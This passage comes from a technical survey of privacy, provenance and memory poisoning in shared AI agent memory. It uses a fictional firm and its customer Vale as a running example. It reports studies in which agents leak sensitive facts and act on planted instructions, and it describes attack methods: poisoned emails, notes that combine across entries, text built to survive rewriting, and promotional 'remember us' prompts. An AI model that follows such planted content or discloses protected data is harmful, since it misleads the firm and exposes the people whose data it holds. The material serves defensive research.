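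A refusal can also reveal that information exists. *GATEMEM* instructs the model to refuse when the requester lacks permission, and to report no memory when the information is deleted or missing. If Ben asks about ten customers' payments and the agent refuses only for Vale, he learns that finance has stored information about Vale. The remedy is to give the same reply for forbidden, deleted and missing information, as MemClaw's repaired lookup does.

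Even a model that never states a secret may write differently because of it. In *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026), models wrote stories after being told not to reveal a secret word. When the word was "lighthouse", Claude Opus 4.6 wrote about an old man who climbs a spiral staircase to polish a great lens. When told to actively hide the word "patience", it wrote about smashed plates and reckless driving. Both the allusion to the secret word and the avoidance of it were detectable.

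*Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. All eight refused direct requests for a secret number in their context, but a program trained on each model's harmless replies could still recover short numbers from most of them. More capable models tended to leak more. The attack takes preparation, so Ben wouldn't carry it out by accident. Better refusals would not prevent it, because the information leaks through replies to unrelated requests.

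### Messages to people outside the conversation

An agent also writes to others on behalf of a user who is allowed to see everything in its memory, and it must judge what each recipient needs. *CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 10 invented users, each with about 147 personal facts in memory and about 46 tasks, such as negotiating a lease with a landlord. GPT-5, prompted to take three different attitudes to privacy, labeled facts as necessary or inappropriate for each task. The test used only the labels that were the same under all three.

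A fact counted as leaked if the model revealed it in even one of five runs of any task where it was inappropriate. By this strict measure, GPT-5 leaked 25.1% of the facts and included 56.6% of the necessary ones. GPT-4o leaked the least, 14.8%, but included only 44.0% of the necessary facts. Qwen-3 32B leaked 69.1%. In one example, a model told a landlord that the user's nursing license had been suspended.

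GPT-5's leaks grew from 0.1% of facts after one task to 9.6% after 40 tasks, and repeating the tasks five times brought them to 25.1%. If a model reveals a fact with probability $p$ in each message, the chance that it does so at least once in $n$ independent messages is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

If a model has a 2% chance of leaking a secret in each message, the chance that it leaks the secret at least once in 40 messages is 55%. A model whose error rate looks tolerable in a single test can therefore still leak the secret eventually.

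More cautious prompts reduced GPT-5's leaks but also made it leave out necessary facts. The benchmark's standard prompt is a weakness because it encouraged models to use the memories and didn't mention privacy. The benchmark also uses labels from GPT-5, which may favor that model. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) notes that much of the released dataset lacks labels, which makes the results hard to reproduce.

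*CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 125 workplace cases. In each, an agent finds four necessary and four sensitive pieces of information and writes to a manager, a colleague or someone outside the firm. GPT-5 conveyed 93.0% of the necessary information and disclosed something sensitive in 27.8% of cases. Across nine models, the disclosure rate ranged from 15.8% for DeepSeek-R1, which conveyed only about half of the necessary information, to 50.9% for Grok-3. Agents leaked more in messages to superiors than in messages to subordinates.

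The ordinary user behavior of listing relevant sources for GPT-5 without first removing sensitive ones nearly doubled the share of cases with a leak. A prompt that made the model consider the sender, the recipient and each piece of information lowered that share from 27.8% to 22.1%, but the share of necessary information conveyed also fell, to 84.9%. Larger versions of GPT-4.1 leaked more than smaller ones. Fu and colleagues suggest small models overlook sensitive details in long documents and so can't repeat them.

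Newer models still disclose information they should withhold when a task's wording invites it. *AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) tested 12 agents on 936 tasks involving email, documents and other applications. The tasks were worded to invite unnecessary disclosure, for example by asking for a briefing that the recipient could understand without opening other documents. Claude Opus 5 in the harness Claude Code had the lowest leak rate, at 32.5% of tasks, while Gemini 3.8 Flash in Google's harness leaked in 94.4%. In one case, GPT-6 Astra had to send a hiring manager an update on a candidate and included a sensitive background-check record.

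These rates aren't comparable with those in the earlier tests, and the information came from applications rather than agent memory, but the pattern is still relevant. On average, agents leaked credit-card numbers in 17.1% of cases and personal preferences in 84.7%. They protect information that looks secret in any setting much better than information that is secret only in some settings, such as "Vale pays 60 days late."

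### Combining exclusion with judgment

The argument for relying on the model is that it can judge social situations that fixed rules miss. It could tell Ben to check with finance before promising a refund, without saying why, whereas a filter can only include or remove the whole sentence. It can also recognize that information Ben may see, such as Ada's medical treatment, doesn't belong in her performance review. GPT-5.4 properly answered a high share of the questions in *GATEMEM*, which shows that this ability is real.

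The argument for excluding items is that the result doesn't depend on the model's judgment. A firm can test a rule on every path and expect the same decisions later, while a model may leak different facts each time it receives the same prompt. Changing the model can also make earlier tests invalid. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) describes how further training to make a model more helpful can lead it to share memories it would previously have withheld. A model that has read the sentence about Vale may also act on it without mentioning late payments, for example by advising Ben against a refund. A filter that checks only the finished answer would miss this.

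The two approaches also solve different problems. *PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand et al., 2026), a benchmark for agents that several people share, labels each piece of information by whether it is appropriate for the task and by which users may access it. Fixed rules suit the access decision if the items are reliably labeled, but deciding what is appropriate for the task usually takes judgment. The firm should therefore keep the billing sentence out of Ben's context and let the model choose among the notes he may read.

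A separate check can make that second judgment instead of the agent doing the task. Goel, Lavoie and colleagues (2026) argue in *HEAMS* that an agent trying to finish a job is badly placed to guard information that would help it. They put the check in the memory system, where a model compares each retrieved item with a plain-language policy before the agent receives it. In their experiments, which cover only memory held for a single user, such checks could reduce inappropriate disclosure, but the agent became less helpful. Because a model still makes the decision, the check can add to a fixed rule on billing data but can't replace it.

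Excluding items one by one can also fail, because items that are harmless alone can reveal a secret together. In *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) built 288 cases in which no single session reveals a sensitive fact but the whole history does. The answering model, the small Qwen3.5-9B, had instructions not to volunteer private facts that the task didn't need. With the full history, it still stated the complete fact in at least two of three tries in 22.9% of cases. With memories retrieved by six systems, it did so in 5.9% to 13.9% of cases, depending on the system.

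Suppose one note that Ben may read places Vale on payment schedule C, and another explains that schedule C is for customers who pay more than 45 days late. A filter wouldn't flag either note as a leak, but the support agent could combine them in its answer. In a separate test, Yang and colleagues found that removing the clues that connect such records can stop the model from stating the full fact, even when the details remain visible. Here the firm could restrict the explanation of schedule C to finance and still let Ben read the note about Vale.

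## Provenance: tracing where a memory came from

The firm can stop Ben from seeing billing notes only if the store records which notes came from billing. *PROV-DM*, a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), defines provenance as information about the people, things and activities involved in producing a piece of data, which others can use to judge how reliable the data is. For a memory item, provenance is the record of who or what produced it, from which sources, when and by what steps.

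Provenance is different from authentication, truth and permission, though it is easily confused with them. Authentication can confirm that the finance agent wrote "Vale pays 60 days late". Provenance adds that the agent wrote it for Ada from two invoices. Even with that provenance, the sentence is misleading because it leaves out the dispute over the damaged delivery. Provenance also doesn't determine whether Ben may read the sentence, although a permission rule can use provenance to decide.

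A memory can have a clear history and plenty of support and still be wrong. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues, 2026) describes an IBM system that extracts lessons from an agent's past tasks, merges similar ones into guidelines, and records how many lessons support each guideline. One guideline with a high count covered services that return long lists in pages. It told the agent to keep requesting pages until one held fewer items than the page limit. The agent assumed a limit of 20, but the service returned 5 items per page by default, so the agent stopped after the first page. The guideline failed whenever the agent guessed the limit wrongly, and the team had to rewrite it by hand.

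### What to record

A useful record for the sentence about Vale would contain the following.

| Field | Vale's case | What the firm can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Writer | The finance agent, with its instance and model version | Find other items from a faulty agent |
| Person served | Ada | See whose access the agent was using |
| Sources | Two invoices, with their versions | Check the claim and apply billing's restrictions |
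| Times | When the agent ran the query and when it saved the sentence | Notice that newer invoices exist |
| Steps | A database query, then a summary by a model | See where details may have dropped out |
| Approvals | None | See whether anyone has allowed more readers |

Existing designs cover different parts of this list. *MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) stores who wrote each memory and when, its trust level, and links to the memories it came from, but has no separate fields for the person served or for approvals. Liu's design stores the audience, how confidently the system identified the participants, and which version of the access policy applied.

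Ordinary code should fill in these fields, because a model could invent a source or leave one out. In Liu's design, a program assigns every source identifier from the records that a step used, and the system withholds any item whose list of sources is incomplete or contains extras. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) takes the source from the channel through which the information arrived, and approvals from events in the user interface. If a web page contains the words "confirmed by Ada", they stay in the text and never reach the approvals field.

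The record also needs its own access rules. If Ben can't read the sentence but can see that its sources are two overdue invoices for Vale, he has learned most of its content.

### What signatures and hashes add

A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a piece of data. If anyone changes the data, the fingerprint no longer matches. The firm can store a hash of the two invoices with the sentence and later detect whether the invoices have changed. The hash doesn't show what changed, or whether the sentence described the invoices fairly. A hash of a short, predictable text can reveal the text, because someone can compute the hashes of likely sentences until one matches.

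A digital signature ties an item to a writer. The writer signs with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly this text. MemLineage signs every item together with its provenance fields and adds a hash to a log that accepts only additions, so nobody can change an item's history undetected. Deleting an item adds a marker but leaves the original log entry in place, which may conflict with a duty to erase data. Signing takes only about 0.03 milliseconds, and checking a signature takes about 0.08.

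A signature shows only who signed a memory item. Suppose a finance agent reads a document from an outside vendor, summarizes it and signs the summary. A week later, another agent retrieves the summary and finds the finance agent's valid signature. Unless the summary links to the vendor's document, nothing shows that the content came from outside the firm.

Ouyang and Hou tested this difference with three scripted attacks that tried to get outside content into memory and have an agent act on it later. Signatures alone stopped only the attack in which the outsider wrote to the store without a registered key. In the other two, the agent itself wrote the content to memory, so it had a valid signature. Adding links to sources stopped all three. Because the scripts were fixed, these tests confirm that the mechanism works as designed but don't give a realistic failure rate. In a small trial with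 a live model, GPT-5.3-Codex attempted the forbidden action in 5 of 20 runs without protection and in none with MemLineage. The true rate with MemLineage could still be as high as 16%.

### How summaries lose their restrictions

Suppose a nightly job merges the sentence about Vale with a support ticket that reads "Vale's delivery arrived damaged, and Vale wants a refund". The summary is "Vale, a late payer, wants a refund for a damaged delivery." It looks like support information, but "a late payer" comes from billing. If the store gives the summary the ticket's permissions, Ben can read billing data, but if it uses billing's permissions, Ben's team can't read a summary of its own ticket.

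Software that merges items sometimes discards the record of where they came from. Jayaram and colleagues found that an early version of their merging step rebuilt each item's metadata from a fixed list of fields and dropped everything else without raising an error. The lost data included the count of supporting lessons and a tag that another team relied on. They now compare the total count before and after every merge and carry over unchanged any lesson the model leaves out.

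Models also drop the source when they rewrite text. *When Memory Becomes Authority* (Zhan, Guo et al., 2026) tested this with 350 pairs of conversation histories. Both histories in a pair contained the same claim, but in one the user stated it, and in the other it came only from a source such as a tool's output or the assistant's own suggestion. Seven models turned the histories into memories under seven sets of instructions, most adapted from existing memory systems. The researchers counted how often a memory gave a claim more authority than its source did, for example by recording the assistant's suggestion as the user's decision. The finance agent makes this kind of error if it records Ben's wish to stop Vale's credit as Ada's decision.

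Claims gained authority they should not have had in 48 of the 49 combinations of model and instructions, and in 17.8% of cases on average. The remaining combination avoided this error only by saving none of the claims. Omissions also lowered the average, because the models left out 74.0% of the claims. About two thirds of the claims they saved had the error. When the instructions required the models to keep the claim, the error rate rose to 55.8%. Telling them also to preserve who said it, how certain it was and whether anyone had endorsed it reduced the rate to 9.9%.

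Writing the source into the text of a memory helps, but much less than attaching a separate label. Zhan and colleagues gave agents a saved claim and a task in which acting on the claim was forbidden. The agents acted on it in 50.3% of cases when the memory did not mention the source, and in 40.5% when it did. The rate was 2.7% when the memory also had a correct label attached as structured data. Agents often ignore a phrase such as "according to an email", so the store should keep the source in a field that software can check.

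### Four ways to treat a derived memory

Once the store has a record of an item's sources, it needs a rule for who may read the result. Liu describes four treatments.

The store can keep separate versions. Finance gets a summary with the late payments and support gets one with the damaged delivery, so each team has something useful without seeing the other's data. This takes extra upkeep, since a correction may have to reach several versions. Separation also fails when the useful part is the connection between the sources, as in "Vale is withholding payment because the delivery arrived damaged."

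For a summary like that, the store can admit only the readers whom all the sources have in common:

$$\text{readers}(d) = \bigcap_{s \in \text{sources}(d)} \text{readers}(s)$$

Here $d$ is the derived memory, and $\bigcap$ means the people who appear in every source's list. The summary's readers can learn only what they could have read in the sources, but the group of readers shrinks quickly. Suppose an agent adds a sales note to the summary about Vale.

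| Source | Readers |
|---|---|
| Billing note: Vale pays late | Ada, Carla, Dan |
| Support ticket: a delivery arrived damaged | Ada, Ben, Eva |
| Sales note: Vale may change suppliers | Ada, Ben, Farid |

The summary reads "Vale is withholding payment over a damaged delivery and may leave, so settle the claim before the contract comes up for renewal." Six people can read at least one of its sources, but only Ada can read all three, so only she can read the summary. Ben, who has to settle the claim, can't see it, and if Ada leaves the firm, nobody can. Larger groups don't prevent this. In a firm of 100 people where each source is open to 30, and the three groups are unrelated, the expected number of people who can read all three is $100 \times 0.3^3 = 2.7$.

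Someone with the authority can instead explicitly release the summary. A finance manager might approve it for Ben, or approve a reworded version that leaves out the payments. In Liu's design, the approval never passes to anything derived from the item. If an agent could read a source only because of such an approval, the system won't save a new memory made from it. This keeps one approval from spreading through later summaries, but people may have to approve similar text repeatedly.

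The last treatment is to suppress the memory, either by not creating it or by quarantining it. Liu uses this when the sources are incomplete. Suppressing every derived memory wastes work. In eight small test cases, a derived item stayed available every time under the common-reader rule and never under blanket suppression. Those cases provide little evidence of how often the common-reader rule would leave a firm's memory with no readers, because the owner of Liu's personal agent belongs to every audience.

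All these treatments depend on which sources the store counts. If it counts everything the agent saw during a session, it will restrict far too much. Zhan and colleagues tried a comparable rule for actions, labeling every memory by the least authoritative source anywhere in the history. Forbidden actions fell to 5.1%, but so did permitted ones. When the labels instead followed each claim's actual source and the text also named that source, agents completed 53.9% of the permitted actions. Ouyang and Hou found the same in 13 constructed cases that mixed trusted and outside content. A rule that distrusted the whole context allowed none of the legitimate actions, while one that checked the source of each value allowed nine.

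Xu and colleagues therefore set limits for each claim within a memory. A claim gets no more authority than its least trusted supporting source, unless the system has recorded a decision to give it more. Their rule limits what an agent may do with a memory, but a store could limit who may read each claim in the same way. Ben could then read the part of the summary about the delivery, while only finance could read the words "a late payer".

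### MAP-Graph

The methods covered so far decide whether each reader may see a memory, but a memory that someone is allowed to read can still be based on weak sources. *MAP-Graph* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, August 2026) presents a system that uses one set of provenance records for both problems. It stores users, agents, tools, documents, messages, memories, claims and actions as points in a graph, and connects them with links such as "derived from", "written by" and "used for action". The system traces a summary to its original sources by following the "derived from" links.

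Permission is a hard condition. A derived memory gets the readers common to its sources, or only the agent that wrote it if there are none, and the system removes forbidden items before it ranks the rest. If permission merely lowered an item's score, a forbidden item that matched the question very closely could still come out on top. Trust is a matter of degree, so doubtful evidence moves down the list without disappearing. The score of memory $m$ for question $q$ and agent $a$ is its similarity to the question times its trust:

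$$\text{score} = s(m,q) \cdot \rho(m,a), \qquad \rho = S \cdot I \cdot F \cdot P \cdot V \cdot A$$

The system caps $\rho$ at 1 and sets the six factors as follows.

| Factor | Value |
|---|---|
| $S$, source trust | The lowest trust value among the original sources, or 0.80 if the record lists none |
| $I$, integrity of the history | 1, times 0.25 if any ancestor is untrusted or poisoned, times 0.45 if any is private, times 0.15 if any is revoked |
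| $F$, loss through rewriting | 1, minus 0.08 for a message from an agent, 0.10 for a summary and 0.03 for each transformation of an earlier memory, but at least 0.35 |
| $P$, permission | 1 if the agent may read the item, otherwise 0 |
| $V$, verification | 1 plus 0.05 for each highly trusted ancestor, up to 1.20 |
| $A$, reliability of the writer | 0.95 by default |

Suppose Ben's support agent asks how to settle Vale's complaint. The firm assigns its ticket system a trust value of 0.90, which counts as highly trusted, and a web forum 0.40. The store holds a ticket, a summary of that ticket, a summary of an anonymous forum post, and the billing note.

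| Item | $s$ | $S$ | $I$ | $F$ | $P$ | $V$ | $A$ | Trust $\rho$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket: the delivery arrived damaged | 0.86 | 0.90 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.05 | 0.95 | 0.898 | 0.772 |
| Summary of the ticket | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1 | 0.87 | 1 | 1.05 | 0.95 | 0.781 | 0.703 |
| Summary of the forum post: Vale invents damage | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.87 | 1 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.083 | 0.074 |
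| Billing note: Vale pays 60 days late | 0.91 | – | – | – | 0 | – | – | – | Removed |

Ranking by similarity alone would put the billing note first and the ticket last. Applying the permission filter and the trust product puts the ticket first, with its summary close behind, and leaves the forum rumor with almost no weight.

The system checks again before the agent acts, since evidence good enough for an answer may be too weak for a payment. The required trust is 0.30 for an answer, 0.60 for other actions of low or medium risk, and 0.85 for high-risk actions. If the agent relies only on the ticket summary, the summary's trust score of 0.781 is enough to answer Ben or book a replacement. For a large refund that the firm classes as high-risk, the system would ask for confirmation or a new check. It also blocks any high-risk action that relies on a memory with an untrusted, private or revoked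 ancestor.

Some of these settings would cause trouble in the firm. If billing data counts as private, the note about Vale gets only 0.45 of its normal trust even when Ada's agent reads it, although being private doesn't make the note less accurate. The settings would then always block a high-risk action based on the note, such as stopping Vale's credit, even for finance. However, a memory with no recorded source can reach $0.80 \times 0.95 = 0.76$, enough for a medium-risk action. If none of its references carries a list of readers, every agent in the task may also read it. A firm should reverse those defaults so that missing provenance fails closed.

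The final check also compares only the most trusted supporting memory with the threshold. A refund based on the summary could pass because the agent also retrieved the ticket, even if the ticket doesn't justify the amount.

### Results on 2,700 tasks

Wang and colleagues tested MAP-Graph on 2,700 synthetic tasks from office work, software engineering and research. In each, four agents running on the small model Qwen2.5-7B worked in turn and proposed an action, and the system had to allow it, block it, remove sensitive parts or ask for a new check. MAP-Graph succeeded in 94.96% of the tasks. A version that had the same kinds of labels on each memory but did not trace ancestors succeeded in 74.67%. That version let through 43% of the attempts to read forbidden memories, while MAP-Graph let through none.

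The success rate is generous because it counts any cautious response as a success when an action should not go ahead. MAP-Graph chose exactly the right response in 72.70% of tasks. Of its 737 wrong choices, 601 were cautious responses of the wrong kind, such as removing details when it should have blocked the action. In another 95, it held up actions that should have gone ahead. In the other 41, all in the tests of how risky an action was, it allowed actions that it should have stopped.

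Switching off the permission filter raised success to 96.00% and exact choices to 78.63%, because the agents had more text to work with, but it also let every observed attempt to read a forbidden memory succeed. The measured leak rate stayed at zero because the later check still stopped the agents from acting on most of what they had read. Tests of the final outputs alone would therefore have favored the version without the filter.

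The results depended on correct labels, which the benchmark supplied. Each method ran once over the full set of tasks, which were built from templates. On a subset run with another small model, GLM-4-9B, MAP-Graph succeeded slightly less often than the version without tracing (86.30% against 88.89%), though it allowed fewer unsafe actions. The most important limit for the firm is that the system wiped its memory after every task. The sentence about Vale causes trouble a week after the agent writes it, and a real store would build summaries on summaries for months. The experiment did not test whether the links survive such repeated summarizing.

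### When the sources are unclear

Suppose the finance agent writes "Vale pays 60 days late and is probably short of cash." The first claim comes from the invoices. The second draws on what the model learned in training about companies that pay late, so there is no document to link to. The record can name the model version and mark the second claim as an inference. That inference should keep billing's restrictions, because the agent would not have drawn it without the invoices.

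The opposite mix-up is harder to detect. The model may have seen news reports in training that Vale pays late, and might have written the same sentence without reading the invoices closely. The record would still list the invoices as sources, because these links show which text was in the model's context, not which text influenced it. This errs on the safe side for permissions, but not for judging the evidence, since a reader will assume that the invoices support everything in the sentence.

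An agent can also paraphrase a memory without citing it. After reading the billing note, it might save the advice "Be careful with refunds for Vale." Software can catch this by linking the new item to everything the agent had just retrieved, at the price of restricting harmless notes from the same session. MemLineage can instead have a second model score how strongly each retrieved item influenced the new text, and count only links above a threshold. These scores may fade as agents rewrite each other's notes. Ouyang and Hou worked through a case in which the score starts at 0.9 and loses 30% with each rewriting:

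$$w_k = 0.9 \times 0.7^{\,k-1}$$

By the fifth rewriting the score is 0.22, which is below a threshold of 0.30, so the link is gone and MemLineage by default treats the item as trusted. Operators can choose a stricter setting that blocks sensitive actions based on items without a source, but it also blocks a reminder a user saved directly, unless the user confirms it.

If the original conversation still exists, a model can search it later for the source of a memory. Zhan and colleagues had Qwen3.7-Max pick the message that mainly supported each of 4,453 memories, and its choices matched the reference labels 98.7% of the time. Picking one message works for a single fact, but the merged summary about Vale needs links to both the billing note and the ticket.

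Memory from outside the firm may arrive with claims about its own provenance. Ben might paste in notes from another assistant that read "Vale always pays on time. Source: billing. Approved by Ada." The store should record that Ben pasted the text and that its origin is unknown, and treat the stated source and approval as part of the text. The policy in Zhan and colleagues' benchmark gives the user's authority to whatever the user states directly, so a system that relies on chat roles alone, and can't tell pasted text from typed text, would treat these notes as Ben's own statement. A signature from the other assistant's provider could show that nobody has altered the notes since the export, but someone in finance would still have to check the invoices to find out whether Vale pays on time.

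## Planted memories and what a memory may authorize

A dishonest customer could deliberately plant the kind of false note that Ben might paste in good faith. Suppose Vale emails support about the damaged delivery and adds that finance has exempted Vale from credit checks. The support agent summarizes the email and saves the exemption in the shared store as a fact about Vale. Three weeks later, while preparing a large order for Vale, the finance agent finds the note and skips the credit check. Causing an agent to store false or manipulative content that affects its later behavior is called memory poisoning.

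A malicious instruction hidden in an email, known as a prompt injection, normally influences a model only while the email is in its context. But if the injection gets an agent to save a planted memory, any related task can bring that memory back without further action by the attacker. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email that falsely says the user prefers to have invoices forwarded to a certain address. An agent without memory may leak one invoice, but an agent that saves the preference may forward all later ones.

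Sharing memory makes this worse because one agent can read the email and another can do the damage. The support agent can't waive a credit check, so the email could do little through that agent alone. The finance agent can waive it, but it sees only another agent's note, with nothing to suggest that the claim came from Vale.

### How planted content gets into memory

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, June 2026) describes four ways in which agents write to memory. An agent may obey text that tells it to remember something, follow a standing instruction to save whatever looks useful, save a summary when its context fills up, or turn a finished task into a reusable skill. Attackers can exploit all four. A poisoned skill can become more entrenched with use, because some agents revise their own skills and treat every step that ran without an error as sound.

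Dash and colleagues built MPBench, a benchmark of 3,240 cases in which a web page, email, file or other outside source contains planted content. They tested two agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, both running GPT-OSS-120B. After each task, they checked whether the planted content was in the agent's memory. If it was, they opened a new session with a related request and checked whether the agent's behavior reflected it. The table gives both rates in percent, and their product, the share of all attempts that succeeded at both steps.

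| Planted content | OpenClaw: stored | Used, if stored | Both | HERMES: stored | Used, if stored | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A direct request to remember something | 18.3 | 44.2 | 8.1 | 42.7 | 86.3 | 36.8 |
| A request that takes effect when the user agrees to something | 67.9 | 13.8 | 9.4 | 76.0 | 92.8 | 70.5 |
| A repeated claim that ends up in a summary | 45.1 | 11.3 | 5.1 | 85.2 | 69.9 | 59.5 |
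| A false fact in ordinary wording | 8.3 | 5.9 | 0.5 | 64.5 | 42.1 | 27.2 |
| An invented record of past success | 31.7 | 11.7 | 3.7 | 73.3 | 35.5 | 26.0 |
| A harmful step in a saved skill | – | – | – | 58.3 | 61.7 | 36.0 |

HERMES saves information more readily than OpenClaw. It also loads its memory at the start of every session, while OpenClaw reads memory only when it decides to search. Dash and colleagues attribute the gap to these choices, although the study did not rule out other differences between the two agents. The same choices make an agent more useful over long projects, so a firm that restricts memory to reduce the risk also loses some of the benefit.

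Prompt-injection filters helped only partly. The best of the four tested, PromptArmor, flagged 84% of the attacks that contained recognizable signs of manipulation, but only 43% of those that looked like legitimate content. A sentence such as "Vale is exempt from credit checks" is hard to flag because it contains no command and might be true. PromptArmor also wrongly flagged 1% of harmless text. Adapting it to memory attacks did not improve it.

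Filtering is harder still when no single note is harmful. Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *MemPoison*, built a benchmark of 1,227 cases and ran it on ten models. Without defenses, planted memories changed the models' behavior in 55% to 67% of cases. Checks run when a memory was saved worked fairly well against single false records, but much less well against claims split across several notes and against notes that matter only in a particular situation. In the firm, an attacker could plant one note that Vale has a new subsidiary, another that the subsidiary handles refunds, and a third with its account number, each of which would look like routine customer information.

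Another paper called *MemPoison*, by Hongtao Wang and colleagues (2026), presents an attack rather than a benchmark. They designed planted text to survive the rewriting that many memory systems apply before storage, and reached success rates of up to 95%. They point out that when a workplace assistant keeps one memory for a whole chat channel, every member can affect that memory, so a single compromised account can influence what the assistant later tells everyone else.

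### From a stored note to an action

*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, May 2026) measured separately how six models wrote, retrieved and used false memories. The study paired 700 documents, such as news articles, legal filings and code, with false memories about the user. Of the memories, 500 concerned the user's preferences or beliefs, or how the assistant should talk, and 200 concerned actions such as how to handle files. The attack used one reusable template, which another model had refined by trial and error. The table shows how often models saved the false memory when they controlled their own memory tool. The last column shows how often they acted on a false memory about actions when it was in their context and related to the new task.

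| Model | Saved, preferences and behavior | Saved, actions | Acted on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 97.0% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 91.5% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 6.5% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 67.0% | 89% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 81.0% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2% | 88.5% | 80% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely saved a false memory about actions, but it usually acted on one that was already in memory. In a shared store, the model that reads a note may not be the one that saved it. If the support agent's model saves almost anything, the finance agent will still find the planted note among its memories, even if its own model is stricter about what it saves.

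The effect of a planted memory depended heavily on whether the later request was related to it. A separate model that chose memories for the assistant retrieved the false ones for 90% to 98% of related requests, but only 3% to 18% of unrelated ones. Measured from planting to effect, attacks on preferences and behavior succeeded in 41% to 74% of related conversations, depending on the model, and attacks on actions succeeded in 3% to 66%. With unrelated requests, attacks succeeded at most 5% of the time on any model.

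Pulipaka and colleagues also tried 25 attacks by hand on the public websites of ChatGPT and Claude, and 24 worked on each. They picked attacks that had already succeeded in the laboratory, so the result shows that real products were vulnerable but not how often an attack would work. Models released since then may resist better.

Instructing the assistant not to form memories from outside documents helped some models much more than others. With the best such instructions, Claude and Gemini stored no false preferences or behavior. For Kimi K2.6, the instructions reduced the storage rate from 95.0% to 6.2%, but an attack adapted to the defense raised it again to 64.6%. The software around the model also mattered. GPT-5.5 resisted the attack better when it received documents and memory tools in the formats that Claude and Gemini use.

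Email is an obvious way for an attacker to reach the firm. Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, sent disguised messages to five kinds of email assistant. The assistants stored the planted content about 98% of the time and later acted on it about 60% of the time. In one example, the attacker writes that a colleague's address has changed, and the assistant later sends the attacker a message meant for that colleague. Combining a stricter policy on what to save with a check on retrieved items greatly reduced the attack's success and left the assistants almost as useful.

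### How long a planted memory lasts

MemoryDojo, published in November, tests what happens as an agent continues with other work. Yang and colleagues joined ordinary tasks in office work, travel, banking and chat into 155 long runs. They added one malicious instruction to the result of a single tool call, usually in the first session, and let the agent work through the remaining sessions without further interference. The table gives the results with GPT-5.6 Luna for the 93 runs whose tasks all came from one area, using instructions refined for each memory system.

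| Memory system | Stored the instruction | Later tasks that retrieved it | Later tasks in which the agent followed it | Runs with at least one such task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 97.9% | 93.4% | 44.0% | 71.0% |
| Graphiti | 100% | 30.6% | 9.3% | 30.1% |
| Letta | 95.7% | 72.2% | 46.3% | 50.5% |
| Mem0 | 77.4% | 71.7% | 21.0% | 39.8% |
| Memora | 98.9% | 92.8% | 29.8% | 66.7% |

The agent followed a simpler instruction in 8% to 21% of later tasks. Graphiti stored the instruction every time but retrieved it least often. It keeps a full record of each session, but its search returns short facts about how things are related, and these often leave the instruction out. Graphiti did not detect the attack, so its lower rate is a by-product of how it searches.

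The planted instruction also spread within memory. When an agent follows an instruction and then saves a record of its work, the record may contain the instruction. Depending on the system, agents retrieved at least one of these copies in 37% to 63% of the later tasks in which they retrieved the instruction. Yang and colleagues suggest that several copies can make an instruction look like an established requirement.

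The attack was weaker in the 31 runs where the agent started with about 50 earlier conversations in memory and switched between the four areas of work. Letta's agent never followed the instruction in these runs. With Memora, the agent followed it in only 5.3% of later tasks, but it did so at least once in 45% of runs, and even once could do harm if the task involves paying a refund.

None of the three main studies measured a store that several people share. Dash and colleagues excluded shared stores, and in the other two studies each agent had its own memory. The firm's risk could be higher, because more people and documents feed its store, or lower, because planted notes compete with many others.

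### Companies that plant recommendations

Businesses already try to plant memories in other people's assistants. Microsoft (2026) reported in February that its security researchers had spent 60 days examining links to AI assistants in email traffic. They found 50 different prompts, from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, that tried to plant promotional memories. The prompts were typically behind buttons labeled "Summarize with AI". Clicking one opened the user's assistant with a prefilled request for a summary and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. All the companies were real businesses, including one security vendor, and ready-made tools for adding such buttons were freely available.

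Microsoft calls this "AI Recommendation Poisoning", and MITRE ATLAS, a public catalog of attacks on AI systems, has an entry for memory poisoning. Microsoft's report counts attempts but does not measure how many succeeded. Success varied between assistants and over time, and Microsoft could no longer reproduce some behaviors that others had reported.

The buttons are a problem for any defense that trusts the user's own words, because a request written by the company appears in the box where the user normally types. A memory system should therefore record that text as coming from a link and save nothing from it unless the user agrees.

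### Evidence and permission

A store can't keep out every false statement, so what an agent may do with the statements that get in also matters. Suppose the finance agent finds the note "Ada approved the refund." The note is evidence that an approval may exist, so the agent has good reason to look for one. But the note must not serve as the approval itself, because then anyone who can get a sentence into memory could approve refunds.

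Even a true note that Ada approved a refund is a poor substitute for the approval itself. Ada may have approved a different refund or a smaller amount. The firm may already have paid it, or Ada may have changed her mind. An approval comes from someone with the authority to give it and applies to a particular action. The payment system should keep a record of the approval and check it when the agent asks to pay. Other memories need similar treatment.

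| Memory item | What it is good for | What the action requires |
|---|---|---|
| Ada approved the refund | Looking up the approval or asking Ada | A current approval of this refund and amount |
| Vale's bank account has changed | Calling Vale on the number already on file | A change that finance has confirmed |
| Vale is exempt from credit checks | Asking who granted the exemption | An entry in finance's own list of exemptions |
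| Vale pays 60 days late | Looking at the invoices | A credit decision by someone in finance |

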